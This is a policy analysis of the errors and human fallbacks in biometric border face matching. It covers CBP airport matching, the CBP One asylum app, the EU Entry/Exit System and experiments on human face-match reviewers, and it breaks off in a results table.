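| IDEMIA, March 2021 | 0.15% | 0.02% | 422 of 567 | 536 of 567 |
| NEC, October 2018 | 1.29% | 0.99% | 66 of 567 | 111 of 567 |
| IDEMIA, June 2018 | 8.13% | 4.96% | 0 of 567 | 3 of 567 |

The choice of algorithm made the largest difference. On a flight of 420 people with one earlier photograph each, IDEMIA's 2018 algorithm would have missed about 34 passengers and its 2021 algorithm fewer than one. NEC supplied CBP's matching software at the time, but the version tested was more than two years old. Grother and colleagues concluded that agencies and airlines should write regular software updates into their contracts.

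Extra photographs helped every algorithm, which favours frequent visitors over people on their second trip.

The misses also appear to have clustered on certain flights. At a miss rate of 1.29%, NEC's algorithm would fail on five or six passengers in a typical gallery of 420. If those failures were random, only two or three of the 567 flights would have had none, but 66 did. Each gallery came from one region, so the algorithm may have worked better for some regions than others. Differences in photo quality could also explain the pattern. In either case, gate agents on some flights may have to check many more passengers by hand than the average rate would imply.

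Many algorithms failed to match slightly more women than men, but the most accurate ones showed little or no gap. The simulation could not reproduce camera failures or a crowded gate, and the researchers did not know how well their photographs represented real flights. A planned test with CBP's actual images and software did not take place, partly because of the pandemic.

The Department gives more recent figures in the 2025 rule. It requires the system to match at least 97% of the travellers it covers and to accept no more than 0.1% wrongly. CBP estimates that the system matches at least 98% and wrongly accepts 0.02%. At a 98% match rate, about eight people on a flight of 420 would need the manual check, far more than the best algorithms left unmatched in the simulation. Missing gallery photographs and poor pictures probably explain much of the difference, since the developer whose software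 CBP uses ranks in NIST's top five in most categories. Some cameras now have several lenses for passengers of different heights, and some show travellers how to pose, which should reduce the number of poor pictures.

CBP also reports no measurable difference in match rates by age, sex or nationality. It uses nationality as a substitute for race, which it does not record. Comparing nationalities could reveal a problem with travellers from Ghana, for example, but not a difference between Black and white Americans, who have the same nationality.

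The next cameras may make it harder to take good photographs. *CBP seeks walk-through biometric facial comparison at 38 airport terminals* (Kimery, 2026) reports that CBP wants to photograph members of Global Entry, its programme for pre-approved travellers, while they walk. They now have to stop and line up with a camera. Grother and colleagues found that departure photographs already suffered because they were taken without waiting for people to face the camera.

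### The biometric exit rule

Since 1996, Congress has passed a series of laws ordering the government to record departures biometrically, mainly to find out who has stayed too long. The Department of Homeland Security estimates that about 854,000 people who arrived by air or sea overstayed in the 2022 fiscal year, or 3.67% of those it expected to leave.

Before December 2025, CBP could run exit pilots at no more than 15 airports and seaports, and could not require photographs from exempt groups such as children under 14 and people over 79. It reached more airports through voluntary partnerships with airlines. A rule that took effect that month removes the limit and lets CBP photograph every non-citizen of any age wherever they leave the country. Refusing to be photographed can make an arriving traveller inadmissible, or mean that a departing traveller has broken the terms of their stay.

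Exit matching was in use at 32 airports by February 2022, less than half the present number. The Department expects to cover all commercial airports and seaports within three to five years of the rule. In late 2025, Biometric Update reported that, according to CBP, most international passengers already went through face matching at a gate or a booth.

The Department has a good argument for matching faces on arrival, because officers no longer need to scan every passport or take fingerprints on every visit. They can spend more time on interviews, and travellers wait less. On cruise ships, face matching saves about an hour and a quarter per arrival. But the Department estimates that from 2017 to 2029 the programme as a whole costs about $120 million a year and saves about $50 million. It justifies the difference by security benefits that it could not quantify.

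CBP has also promised to suspend face matching at land crossings, and for departures by sea, if it causes significant delays. Face matching would resume when the average processing time fell below 125% of the time for manual checks. This limits delays for travellers overall but hardly helps those whom the system rejects, because their delays barely change the average. If a manual check took 60 seconds, the limit would be 75 seconds. If one traveller in 2,200 lost an hour in secondary inspection, the average would rise by less than two seconds.

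### Who can decline the scan

US citizens may refuse the photograph at the border and ask an officer or gate agent to check their passport instead. Permanent residents cannot refuse, because they are legally non-citizens. Dual nationals who present a foreign passport also count as foreigners unless they can prove their US nationality. CBP can arrange other checks case by case for religious reasons or a disability, and airlines may check families with young children by hand.

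Citizens who decline to be photographed do not always get the simple passport check they should. The Department acknowledges complaints that staff sent some to secondary inspection or told them they could not board. It also concedes some airports may have lacked adequate signs about the photographs. Someone who has heard of these complaints may decide not to risk declining before a flight.

The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which screens passengers and their bags, also uses the same matching service at some bag drops and security checkpoints before passengers reach the gate. A bad gallery photograph could therefore cause failures at bag drop, security and boarding on one journey. Matching is also harder at a central checkpoint because the gallery has to cover many flights. When Grother and colleagues enlarged their gallery from 420 people to 42,000, the miss rate often tripled,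 although the best algorithms still missed fewer than 1% of travellers.

Passengers have been able to decline the scan at security checkpoints and show their identity document to an officer. Few seem to learn this from staff, if the respondents to the Algorithmic Justice League's survey are typical. The TSA is now introducing biometric gates, according to *TSA, CBP expand biometric and digital ID programs for air travel* (Liang, 2026). When a passenger declines the scan at a desk, the officer there can check their document on the spot. Passengers at a gate can have the same choice only if an officer is nearby.

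### Getting a mistake corrected

In the 2025 rule, the Department acknowledges that mismatches have led to improper delays and other harm for some travellers, but it does not say how many. Travellers can complain to CBP's information centre or to the Department's redress programme, DHS TRIP, and can ask CBP to amend a wrong record. For people who fail repeatedly, an amendment is the most useful option because it can remove the cause.

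Travellers first have to find out why the match failed. A missing photograph, a misspelt name and a poor camera angle can all produce the same failed match, and an agent who lets the passenger board has little reason to investigate. Commenters on the draft rule asked for every sign to name a contact for complaints. The Department replied that signs have limited space and direct travellers to a website with links to the complaint services. If the gate agent or secondary officer gave a traveller a note of the likely cause, the traveller could ask CBP to correct a specific problem.

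## The CBP One app and asylum appointments

A passenger whom an airport gate rejects can usually walk to a desk and see an officer. Between January 2023 and January 2025, many people who wanted to ask for asylum at the US border with Mexico had to book an appointment through a phone app, CBP One, before they could see anyone. The app, which CBP directed them to use, required a live picture of the user's face. If it did not accept the picture, they could not book.

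Asylum protects people who fear persecution in their own country for reasons such as race, religion or political opinion. People may apply for it once they are on American soil, whether or not they arrived legally, according to the Associated Press's *U.S. Supreme Court allows Trump to revive key asylum restriction* (2026).

CBP released the app in 2020 as a single portal for its services. On 12 January 2023 it began letting migrants in central and northern Mexico book appointments through the app. Officials were then using a pandemic health order, known as Title 42, to expel most people who lacked travel documents, and the appointments were for people seeking an exception. When the order ended in May 2023, the app became the main way to arrange an asylum appointment at a port of entry (an official border crossing). The Departments of Homeland Security and Justice described how the app worked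 in replies to public comments in *Circumvention of Lawful Pathways* (2023), their asylum rule for the period after Title 42.

One legal services group told the Departments that it used to arrange appointments directly with the ports, and that its clients rarely waited more than four to six weeks. The app replaced this staffed route, which had been open at least to people with a group to help them. After that, many of the group's clients could not get an appointment.

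### The live photograph

The app used liveness detection to check that the camera was pointing at a real person and not at a photograph or video. CBP intended this check to stop brokers from booking appointments in bulk and selling them to migrants. The app then used face matching to check that the person booking was the person who had registered.

| Step | Check | What a person could do after a failure |
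|---|---|---|
| Registration | Photograph; until February 2023, also a liveness check on each person | Try again or get help with the picture |
| Booking | Liveness check, then one-to-one matching with the registration photograph | Try again, or let a relative in the same group take the check |
| Arrival at the port | Officer takes a new photograph to compare with the one from the app | Officer looks up the confirmation number or personal details |

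An officer could correct a failure only at the last step, and people with a failed photograph never got that far.

The software checks for liveness before it compares the face with another photograph, so a failed liveness check is not a false rejection. CBP's Diane Sabatino relied on this distinction when members of Congress asked about errors affecting African and Haitian migrants. According to Defense Daily, Sabatino said the fault was in the liveness detection and CBP had fixed it. Sabatino also gave face-matching rates of 99.5% for travellers from African countries and 98.9% for those from North American countries. But those rates cover people entering or leaving the country, so they do not show how often the app accepted a picture.

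Families had particular trouble at first because the liveness check was slow and the app timed out while parents were registering babies and young children. In February 2023 CBP removed the check from registration, and afterwards only one member of a group had to take it when booking. If each person independently had a 90% chance of passing, all five members of a family would pass only 59% of the time (0.9^5), compared with 90% when only one is tested.

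### What went wrong

Aid groups reported that the photograph failed most often for people with darker skin. Erika Pinheiro, who runs the migrant support group Al Otro Lado, said that many of them could not upload one, according to the BBC's *At US border, tech issues plague new migrant applications*. Some people used construction-site lights to brighten their faces. Pinheiro thought old phones and weak signals probably also contributed. The Border Chronicle's *Facing Bias CBP's Immigration App* carried similar reports from groups helping Haitian and African asylum seekers in Reynosa and Tijuana, near opposite ends of the border.

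These accounts agree with each other and fit NIST's finding that poor light can underexpose dark skin, but they are anecdotes. The groups did not publish counts of attempts and failures, and they could not easily separate the effect of skin tone from the effects of a cheap phone or an overloaded connection.

The DHS inspector general's *CBP Did Not Thoroughly Plan CBP One Risks and Opportunities Implement Improvements* found that CBP had not initially considered the design of the liveness function, the capacity of the supporting systems, the quality of the translations or the fair distribution of appointments. As a result, early users met crashes, frequent error messages and language barriers, and may not have had an equal chance of an appointment. According to FedScoop's *CBP could have better prepared for tech challenges with app, watchdog says*, CBP expanded the app without first carrying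 out a formal risk assessment, and people used the liveness check far more than its supplier had expected.

Overload explains why the photograph failed for so many people, but not why it would fail more often for people with darker skin. CBP said most of the complaints it received about problems affecting people of colour concerned the liveness check at registration, and that aid groups reported fewer errors after CBP removed that check. But at Sabatino's hearing, Congressman Maxwell Frost said complaints were still coming in.

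### The missing test by skin tone

CBP said it had found no sign of meaningful differences by skin tone. In support, the Departments cited a study by the supplier of the liveness software, which reported differences between ethnic groups of tenths of a percent across its worldwide platform. They cited no official test of the app itself. The supplier's average is weak evidence of how the app worked in a shelter in Reynosa, because many of the supplier's other users presumably had better phones, light and connections. CBP could have tested the app by asking volunteers with varied skin tones to use it on cheap phones in dim light.

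Officials also pointed to the number of Haitians using the app. Haitians made up 40% of applicants in one week of February 2023, according to Biometric Update's *More criticism for border live testing app for asylum seekers*. This shows that the app did not shut Haitians out altogether, but not that they had an equal chance. If 1,000 Haitians and 1,000 other people tried to apply, and half of the Haitians but three-quarters of the others succeeded, Haitians would still make up 40% of successful applicants (500 of 1,250).

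CBP's language figures have the same weakness, because people who could not use the app because of their language were unlikely to be among its users. The app was available in English and Spanish, and from February 2023 in Haitian Creole. CBP found that these three languages covered 82% of users, with Russian next at 9%. Some error messages appeared only in English, so a person who could not read English might not have known whether to move into better light or wait for a stronger signal.

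### Too few appointments

Even when the app worked, people had trouble getting an appointment. More than 74,000 people booked one between 12 January and the end of March 2023, or about 940 a day. By mid-2024 CBP was offering 1,450 a day, and the total had passed 765,000, according to the Center for Immigration Studies' *DHS Watchdog Highlights Flaws in the CBP One Interview Scheme*. Appointments were very valuable because officials paroled nearly all the people who had one, letting them into the country temporarily. The Center, which favours lower immigration, put the share at nearly 96%.

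At first CBP released each day's appointments at a set time, and people rushed to claim them. Someone who needed three more attempts at the photograph before the app accepted it could find every appointment gone.

In the May 2023 rule the Departments announced a better method. People would request an appointment, and those CBP selected would have 23 hours to confirm, which gave them time to find daylight, a better phone or someone to help. But confirming now required the live photograph, so anyone who couldn't get one accepted in time would lose the appointment to someone else. The Departments accepted that demand might exceed supply. If, to take an invented figure, 100,000 people were waiting for 1,450 places a day and CBP chose among them at random, someone who lost a place would wait another 69 days on average.

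The new method did not stop all abuse. FedScoop reports that at least ten people made hundreds of registrations to improve their odds. Removing the liveness check from registration made the app easier for families, but it may also have made this abuse easier.

The government had good reasons to want appointments. Border Patrol recorded 221,710 encounters between ports in December 2022, and planners thought encounters could reach 11,000 a day after Title 42 ended. Appointments spread arrivals out, gave officers people's details in advance, and let people wait in shelters away from the border. CBP expected to process several times more people a day at the ports than its 2010 to 2016 average.

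Metering, the system used before the app, was also bad. Starting during the Obama administration, officials limited how many people could apply for asylum each day. The Associated Press reported that the queues were thousands of people long and that many people waited in unsafe makeshift shelters. An app that worked for everyone would have been better, though it could not have created more appointments.

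### The price of arriving without an appointment

From 11 May 2023, officials presumed that most people who entered from Mexico without travel documents were ineligible for asylum if they had passed through a third country on the way. The presumption did not apply to unaccompanied children, or to people who had an appointment at a port, permission to travel under an official parole programme, or a final refusal of asylum from a country on the route. Others could overcome it by proving exceptionally compelling circumstances, such as a medical emergency or an imminent threat to their lives.

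The American Immigration Council's *CBP One* (2025) describes the rule as "essentially requiring" people to use the app. The Departments denied this, pointing in part to an exception for people who came to a port without an appointment and proved that a language barrier, illiteracy, "significant technical failure" or another "ongoing and serious obstacle" had made booking impossible. The exception did not cover anyone who crossed the border elsewhere, even if the app had never worked for them.

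The Departments used "technical failure" to mean a fault in the app itself, such as a server problem that made it crash. Being unable to find an appointment because of high demand did not count, and neither did a brief error. It was less clear whether a person whom the liveness check rejected every day would qualify, because the app was working for other people and each error looked brief on its own. I think such a person had a good argument that the obstacle was ongoing and serious, but the Departments declined to list qualifying situations and chose to judge each case individually.

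### Proving that the app had failed

Asylum officers, who interview people about their fear of persecution, and immigration judges decided whether the exception applied, not the officers at the port.

| Stage | Who decided | What the person had to show |
|---|---|---|
| Screening interview | Asylum officer | A significant possibility of proving the exception at a full hearing |
| Review, if the person asked for it | Immigration judge | That the officer should have let the claim go ahead |
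| Full hearing | Immigration judge | That, more likely than not, it was impossible to use the app |

A person's own testimony could be enough if it was credible, persuasive and specific. This mattered because, as commenters pointed out, a frozen app may not allow a screenshot and CBP often took people's phones in custody. Asylum officers were also trained to draw out relevant facts, so a person could benefit from the exception without knowing about it. But someone who failed to mention the problem when asked might seem less credible if they raised it later. Only 1% of people had a lawyer during the screening process, according to AILA, the immigration lawyers' association.

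One commenter proposed that the government publish a record of when the app was working and when appointments were available. Applicants would have had to prove a failure only if the record showed no problem. The Departments refused to shift the burden of proof, noting that people outside the country have no right to enter at a particular time or in a particular way. Yet CBP could know much more easily than a detained applicant when its app had crashed. CBP was still improving its error logs when the rule took effect, so some failures may have left neither CBP nor the applicant with a useful record.

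An applicant who failed the screening interview could still get a full hearing before an immigration judge by showing the asylum officer a reasonable possibility of persecution or torture. If the officer rejected this claim too, the applicant could ask a judge to review the screening decision, but could not appeal the judge's ruling.

### Turned back before the interview

The exception could help only people who reached an asylum officer. The Departments promised that CBP would not turn anyone away from a port for lack of an appointment, though people without one might wait longer. In practice, officers checked arrivals against a list of the day's appointments before letting them into the port, according to Biometric Update's *CBP One app found to have issues vetting users, security vulnerabilities*. Someone without an appointment therefore depended on the officer checking the list to let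 them in for inspection.

In July 2023 Al Otro Lado, another aid group and several asylum seekers sued the government, alleging that officers were turning back asylum seekers who had no appointment (the case is summarised in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Al Otro Lado v. Mayorkas*). One plaintiff, under the name Luisa Doe, said that CBP staff told her an appointment was "the only way" to seek asylum and threatened to call Mexican officials if she did not leave. The government denied having a turnback policy and cited its public guidance, as the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of California recorded in *Al Otro Lado, Inc. v. Mayorkas* (2024).

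The Center for Gender & Refugee Studies, which represents the plaintiffs, reported two early rulings. The court declined to stop the alleged turnbacks while the case continued (*Court Allows Turnbacks of Asylum Seekers Without CBP One Appointments to Continue*). On 30 September 2024, it considered the government's motion to dismiss and let the case go ahead (*Court Allows Legal Challenge to CBP One Turnback Policy to Proceed*, 2024). Neither ruling settled whether a turnback policy existed. Both sides' accounts could be partly true, because officers at a port can turn people away even when national guidance forbids it.

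If the allegations are right, the human safeguard failed before people reached it. Asylum officers and judges could excuse a person whom the app had locked out, but the officer who controlled access to them did not have to consider the excuse. At an airport, the same officer can hear a traveller's explanation and let them through.

The appointment became even more important in June 2024, when President Biden suspended the entry of many people at the southern border. DHS and DOJ's *Securing the Border* (2024) confirmed the accompanying asylum restrictions, with some changes. Human Rights First (2024), a campaign group, objected that the restrictions in effect limited asylum to people who could get an appointment and survive in Mexico until it took place.

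### After the app

The Trump administration ended the booking function on 20 January 2025 and relaunched the app in March as CBP Home, with a different purpose. The 2023 presumption stopped applying to new arrivals that May. But officials were still applying it to people who had crossed in the previous two years, according to an August court filing by the Center for Gender & Refugee Studies (2025). Some of them may therefore have to prove that they could not use the app to book an appointment.

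In June 2026 the Supreme Court upheld metering, ruling six to three that officials at ports that are at capacity may turn away people without valid travel documents who have not physically crossed the border, according to Law360's *Justices Say Asylum Rights Begin On US Soil*. Lawyers in the case had earlier called the app "essentially a new form of metering", according to the Center for Constitutional Rights' *Ninth Circuit Upholds Rights of Asylum Seekers, Rules "Metering" Turnbacks Unlawful*. The ruling was not about the app, but it would make a similar system riskier for people who cannot use it, because officers at a full port could lawfully stop them on the Mexican side, where they would have no right to an interview.

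A return to appointments would also depend on whether people can seek asylum at that border. In November 2026 the Supreme Court agreed to consider President Trump's ban on asylum there, according to the Associated Press article *Supreme Court to decide whether Trump can ban asylum applications* (2026).

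## The European Union's Entry/Exit System

CBP One photographed people far from any officer who could correct a failure. The European Union's Entry/Exit System (EES) takes photographs and fingerprints at the border crossing, where officers are normally on duty, so it is a fairer test of whether officers can correct the machine's failures. At the worst times in 2026, travellers waited hours to reach those officers.

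The system replaces the passport stamp with an electronic record for people from outside the EU who come for a short stay, with or without a visa. It operates in the 29 countries of the Schengen area: every EU member except Ireland and Cyprus, plus Iceland, Liechtenstein, Norway and Switzerland. Short-stay visitors may spend at most 90 days in the area in any 180-day period. Officers used to count the days from stamps, but the system now does this. Nielsen (2025), the European Commission's director for Schengen, borders and visas, told diplomats that the system would shorten waits, simplify checks, and help to detect identity fraud and people who overstay.

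### Registration and later crossings

On a traveller's first crossing, the border authority creates a file with their name, date of birth, nationality, sex, passport details and a live photograph. People who don't need a visa also give fingerprints from one hand, while visa holders' prints are in a separate visa database. The authority then adds the date, time and place of each entry and exit, under the system's founding regulation (European Union, 2021).

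Some crossings have kiosks where travellers can enter their details before they reach the desk. An officer confirms the details when deciding whether to admit the traveller. A registered traveller can also use a kiosk for the border check itself and may then go through a gate that records the crossing. The border rules that EU Monitor reproduces require the gate to verify the traveller's identity again if it is physically separate from the kiosk, so a traveller who passes at the kiosk can still fail at the gate.

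The founding regulation provides a fallback for most biometric failures:

| Problem | What happens next |
|---|---|
| Live photograph too poor to store | In exceptional cases, the file can use the passport chip's photograph, if it matches the live face |
| Fingerprints temporarily impossible | Traveller gives them on exit or at the next entry |
| Fingerprints permanently impossible, or child under 12 | Exemption |
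| Face does not match the file | Fingerprint check |
| Fingerprints do not match | Face check |
| Identity still in doubt | Search of the database by fingerprints, with or without the face, or by name and passport details |

Face recognition is less accurate for children under 12, and they have no fingerprint check to fall back on after a false rejection. The chip photograph is also little help to someone whose face has changed, because the photograph has to match their live face first.

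At later crossings, the system compares the traveller with the photograph in the file. All 29 countries use the same file, so someone with a poor photograph could fail the check in Lisbon and again in Athens, until an officer replaces the photograph. The regulation's quality standards should keep such photographs rare.

### Where the queues came from

The system started on 12 October 2025. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2025/1534* (2025) gave countries 180 days to phase it in. They had to register 10% of expected crossings by day 30, 35% by day 90 and 50% by day 150. By day 170, they had to register every eligible traveller. Full operation began on 10 April 2026.

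Long waits began well before that. In December 2025 Lisbon's airport suspended the system for three months after waits reportedly reached seven hours, according to Newswav's *EU’s Entry/Exit System rollout delayed until September*. Geneva had queues of five to six hours in the ski season and brought in extra staff, according to Emerging Europe's *Border line*.

In February, the airport association ACI EUROPE, IATA and Airlines for Europe (A4E) warned the Commission about waits of up to two hours, when countries had to register only 35% of crossings. ACI EUROPE's *Airports and airlines call for immediate Schengen Entry/Exit System (EES) review* (2026) warned that summer queues could reach four hours or more. After the requirement rose to 50% in March, waits frequently reached two hours at peak times, International Airport Review reported.

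On the first day of full operation, passengers missed flights, according to A4E's *Entry Exit System disruptions on first day of full operations* (2026). The Commission replied that registering a traveller took 70 seconds on average when the system was working at full capacity. The consumer organisation Which? reported that more than 100 passengers in Milan missed a flight to Manchester because of three-hour queues. The airline, easyJet, offered them free seats on flights five days later, but some paid heavily to leave sooner.

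At the Commission's figure of 70 seconds per registration, an officer working continuously can register only 51 people an hour. A flight with 180 unregistered passengers would take one officer three and a half hours, or five officers 42 minutes, even if every scan succeeded at the first attempt.

Failed matches would add much less work. If 2% of travellers failed and each needed four extra minutes with an officer, the average time per traveller would rise by less than five seconds. The 2% is hypothetical, and the four minutes is IATA's assumption for a manual check.

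The reported causes also point to problems with registration, staffing and equipment, which better face recognition would have done little to fix. In *European airlines warn of new border rules breakdown during peak travel period*, Rose (2026) described shortages of border guards, infrastructure and automated equipment, with some flights still half empty when their boarding gates closed. Months after the launch, automated border gates in France could not read British or American passports, according to Emerging Europe.

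Recognition errors may still have lengthened some queues. The Commission's headline totals include crossings and refusals of entry but not failed matches. By July, the system had recorded 110 million journeys and about 44,500 refusals, according to IamExpat's *Summer delays expected at airports as EU rejects calls to pause EES*. The most common reason for refusal was that the visitor could not justify the trip, followed by overstaying.

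Registration is a large one-off task for each visitor, so queues should shorten as more people return with a file. Flight-delay data are consistent with this. EUROCONTROL, which coordinates European air traffic, compared the summers of 2025 and 2026 in six Schengen countries. Corry (2026), in *EUROCONTROL data snapshot examines EES impact on flight delays*, reports that the system's effect on delays was limited across the network and shrank over the summer. The share of delays that airlines attributed to immigration, customs and health checks rose in the mornings by about 5.3 percentage points in Germany and 4.2 in France, but fell by 6.9 points at 8 a.m. in Portugal.

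However, flight delays are a poor measure of what passengers went through, because an aircraft that leaves on time without 100 of its passengers is not counted as delayed.

### How many officers the desk needs

Suppose 1,000 travellers an hour use a crossing's automated checks, which refer 5% of them, or 50 people, to a desk with three officers. Each officer handles 20 cases an hour, so together they can handle all 50, with room for 10 more, although travellers wait a little when several arrive at once.

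If the referral rate doubles to 10%, the desk receives 100 people an hour and the queue grows by 40 an hour. After three hours 120 people are waiting, and the last of them will wait two hours.

| Referral rate | Officers | Referred per hour | Desk capacity per hour | Queue after three hours | Wait for the last person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 3 | 50 | 60 | No lasting queue | Short |
| 5% | 2 | 50 | 40 | 30 | 45 minutes |
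| 10% | 3 | 100 | 60 | 120 | 2 hours |
| 10% | 4 | 100 | 80 | 60 | 45 minutes |
| 10% | 6 | 100 | 120 | No lasting queue | Short |

The officers have the same power to correct the machine in every row, but how long a traveller waits for them to use it varies. Moving one officer to another task creates a 45-minute wait even though the machines are working as well as before. With three officers and a 10% referral rate, a traveller whose flight leaves in 90 minutes may miss it before anyone has looked at the case.

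To clear 100 people an hour, three officers would have to cut each case from three minutes to one minute and 48 seconds.

An average over all travellers would hide these delays, as it would at American crossings. In the two-hour case, referred travellers wait an hour on average, but averaged over all 3,000 people who use the crossing, the delay is only six minutes.

First registration puts the most pressure on the desk because an officer has to confirm every new file. The referral rate for unregistered travellers is therefore effectively 100%, and kiosks help only by shortening each case.

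### Switching off the biometrics

Border authorities could also shorten the queue by collecting less data. For a limited period after 10 April, the European Union's 2025 regulation let them stop registering biometrics at a border crossing point for up to six hours if exceptional traffic made waits excessive. Officers still had to record each traveller's details and their entry or exit.

This power lasted 90 days, extended automatically by 60 days if fewer than 80% of the files from the phase-in contained biometrics. It expired on 6 September, so the extension must have applied, and more than a fifth of those files must have lacked biometrics. Markus Lammert, a Commission spokesperson, said in January that the flexibility would help countries to "avoid summer travel chaos" (Euronews, 2026).

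Countries used the rule allowing six-hour pauses at individual crossings, and some may have gone further. Which? reported that Greece had suspended EES checks for British passport holders, which is hard to reconcile with that rule. Officers at Porto and Lisbon also suspended checks temporarily. In August, *EES faces more operational constraints at checkpoints* (Macdonald, 2026) described authorities switching the system off when too many users overwhelmed it.

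On 1 July, airports and airlines asked the Commission to give countries a broader power to suspend the system whenever passenger numbers exceeded border capacity (CAPA, *ACI EUROPE, A4E and IATA call for 'immediate intervention'*). By then some queues had reportedly reached five hours (The Connexion, *European airports at ‘critical point’ due to EES, warns trade body*). At the end of July, Olivier Jankovec, the head of ACI EUROPE, said the waits had begun to deter people from travelling to Europe (Kemble, 2026, *EES 'undermining' Europe's reputation as an 'efficient' destination, ACI Europe warns*).

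Nine countries, including France, Germany and Italy, asked to keep the power to suspend the system after September (Corry (2026), *No more opt-outs for airport queues*). The Commission considered the problems local, and a spokesperson said it was working with the few countries that had difficulties at some of their crossings (The Connexion, *Is the EU set to relax September’s strict EES implementation?*). The same article mentioned a French press report that suspensions would remain possible, but the Commission refused to extend the suspension period (Corry (2026), *TOMORROW is the BIG change to EU border gate flexibility on EES*).

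Pausing biometric registration frees officers at once and spares travellers whose faces or fingerprints would have failed. But anyone who passes without registering has to register on a later trip, so repeated pauses prolong the period of heavy registration.

Early reports after the emergency power expired put the average wait at 13 minutes (Corry, 2026, *EU border checks tighten as EES emergency flexibility expires TODAY*), but queues reached 41 minutes at Charles de Gaulle in Paris and two and a half hours in Prague. The port of Dover had not yet begun biometric checks for ferry passengers (Rowland, 2026, *EES border checks tighten (in theory) today*).

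In October airlines and airports proposed six changes, including wider use of pre-enrolment, in which travellers submit their data before the border check (Liang (2026), in *Airlines, airports demand overhaul of EU biometric border checks*). Pre-enrolment would shorten each case at the desk. In December the travel industry again called the waits "unacceptable" (Cudahy (2026), in *EES waits at Europe airports 'unacceptable,' travel sector says*).

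### When a lawful visitor looks like an overstayer

Pausing checks at departure can leave a traveller with a recorded entry but no recorded exit. Travelling for Business reports that officers sometimes look at the passport and let the person leave without a stamp or an electronic record. The power to pause covered only biometrics, so officers who did this during a pause were omitting other data they still had to collect.

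Suppose a visitor enters on 1 June and leaves on 10 June. If nobody records the exit, the system keeps counting and reaches 90 days on 29 August. It then flags the visitor and adds them to a list of overstayers that national authorities can consult, although they stayed only ten days. The record will still be wrong on their next trip, even if their face matches. Old immigration refusals caused the same kind of problem at Britain's gates.

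Nothing alerts the visitor to the error, so they may not discover it until they next try to enter. An officer could then refuse them entry. In Spain they could also face a fine, which starts at around €500 for less serious offences and can reach €10,000.

An officer's review can fail, as it did for Michelle O'Gorman, a British traveller. When she was leaving Portugal through Faro airport on 28 March 2026, officers said she had overstayed and could not return to the Schengen area for 180 days. She had spent 61 days there and had the stamps to prove it, but said the officers refused to listen, according to The Spanish Eye (2026), which retold a report in the Telegraph. With help from the travel journalist Gill Charlton, she sent scans of her passport to the Portuguese authorities. Within hours, officials in Lisbon confirmed the 61 days and said she could return.

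This happened during the phase-in, when the European Union's 2025 regulation required officers to disregard the automatic day count and barred them from taking an adverse decision solely because an entry or exit was missing from the system. The article attributes the incident to an apparent system error but does not establish what went wrong. By O'Gorman's account, the officers at Faro had her passport and could have counted the stamps, as officials in Lisbon later did. A refusal of entry requires a reasoned decision, but she was leaving and received nothing in writing that she could challenge.

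It is unclear how common such mistakes are. In February Nielsen told members of the European Parliament that countries had refused entry about 16,000 times in the first four months, roughly a quarter of the time for overstaying (The Connexion's *EU Entry-Exit System flags 4,000 Schengen overstayers*). Officers were supposed to ignore the automatic list of overstayers at the time, so they should have based those refusals on stamps or on a check of the individual records, but the total does not show whether they did.

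A failed match could also corrupt a travel record. If the face and fingerprint checks both fail and the database search misses the existing file, an officer may create a second one. The entry could then be in one file and the exit in the other, which would make a lawful visitor look like an overstayer. The Royal Netherlands Marechaussee, the Dutch border police, lists duplicate files among the system's known problems, along with missing or incorrect records of crossings. It attributes these problems to technical or operational limitations in general, so the share caused by failed matches is unknown. It also warns that a faulty record can cause gates to reject the traveller.

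Travellers can ask for a correction at the desk or in writing. Britain's Foreign Office updated its advice in August, telling people to raise errors with officers at their next crossing and to carry evidence. The Commission points travellers to the data protection authority of the country concerned and to an online calculator for working out their remaining days before they travel. Checking early is safer because the Marechaussee warns that it may need the full 45 days the law allows to answer a written request, so a person who travels every month could reach the border again before getting an answer. It also warns that it cannot always correct the system immediately because some functions are not yet available.

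The traveller also has to find the proof. Routine passport stamping ended with the phase-in, so recent visitors rely on boarding passes and bookings, and officers have asked some people for six months of travel history. If travellers received an electronic receipt at each departure, they could notice a missing exit record the same day, while the evidence was still easy to find.

Until then, officers at the desk will do much of the checking. If reconstructing someone's travel history takes ten minutes, an officer who normally handles 20 cases an hour can handle only six of these.

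## Experiments on people who review face matches

An officer can check a traveller's dates against boarding passes and bookings, but after a failed face match the officer has to compare a face with a photograph, often knowing that a machine has just failed to match the two. Psychologists have tested how well people do this, mostly with pairs of photographs on a screen. A genuine pair shows the same person twice, and a mismatched pair shows two different people. Rejecting a genuine pair is the human equivalent of a false rejection by the machine.

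### Passport officers without a machine

People may overestimate how well they can match strangers' faces because they recognise their friends in almost any picture. In *Passport Officers' Errors in Face Matching*, White, Kemp and colleagues (2014) tested staff at the Sydney passport office who routinely check applicants' identities. In the most realistic test, 34 students took identity cards from desk to desk and presented them to 30 officers. For each card, the officer's laptop showed, for ten seconds, a photograph of either the student or someone who looked similar. The officers wrongly rejected 6% of the valid photographs and wrongly accepted 14% of the fraudulent ones.

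The conditions were easier than at a border. The photographs were only days old, and the researchers had to pick each impostor's picture from a small, varied group of students. A real impostor can look for a passport whose owner resembles them.

Older photographs made genuine pairs much harder to recognise. Two years later, 27 officers and 38 students compared new pictures of the same people with their two-year-old photographs or their current identity documents. The two groups combined accepted only 70.9% of the genuine pairs but rejected 89.4% of the mismatched ones. White and colleagues suggest that this is because a photograph looks less like its owner as it ages, but no more like anyone else. Old photographs therefore mainly cause false rejections, by people as well as by machines.

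The officers in the study had spent an average of more than eight years in the job, but length of service did not predict accuracy in any of the tests. On a standard photo test they scored 79.2%, compared with 81.3% for the general public, a difference that could be due to chance. Some officers made no mistakes, while others scored below 70% on tests where guessing would give 50%.

White and colleagues think officers don't learn from practice because they rarely find out whether they were right. Their participants were passport issuers, not border guards, and other groups may do better. In *Automated face recognition assists with low‐prevalence face identity mismatches but can bias users*, Mueller, Hancock and colleagues (2024) cite a German study in which passport officers outperformed novices, although the longest-serving officers did worse than newer ones.

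### When the machine has already answered

Fysh and Bindemann (2018), in *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching*, designed three experiments to imitate the supervision of passport gates. In each, 30 students judged 195 genuine pairs and 15 mismatched pairs. A label beside each pair read "same", "different" or "unresolved". In the first two experiments, the label was right for 60% of the pairs and wrong for 20%. The researchers told one group to ignore the labels and another to check them carefully.

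| Instruction | Type of pair | Accuracy with a right label | Accuracy with "unresolved" | Accuracy with a wrong label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore the label | Genuine | 81% | 76% | 72% |
| Ignore the label | Mismatched | 69% | 63% | 61% |
| Check the label | Genuine | 85% | 74% | 66% |
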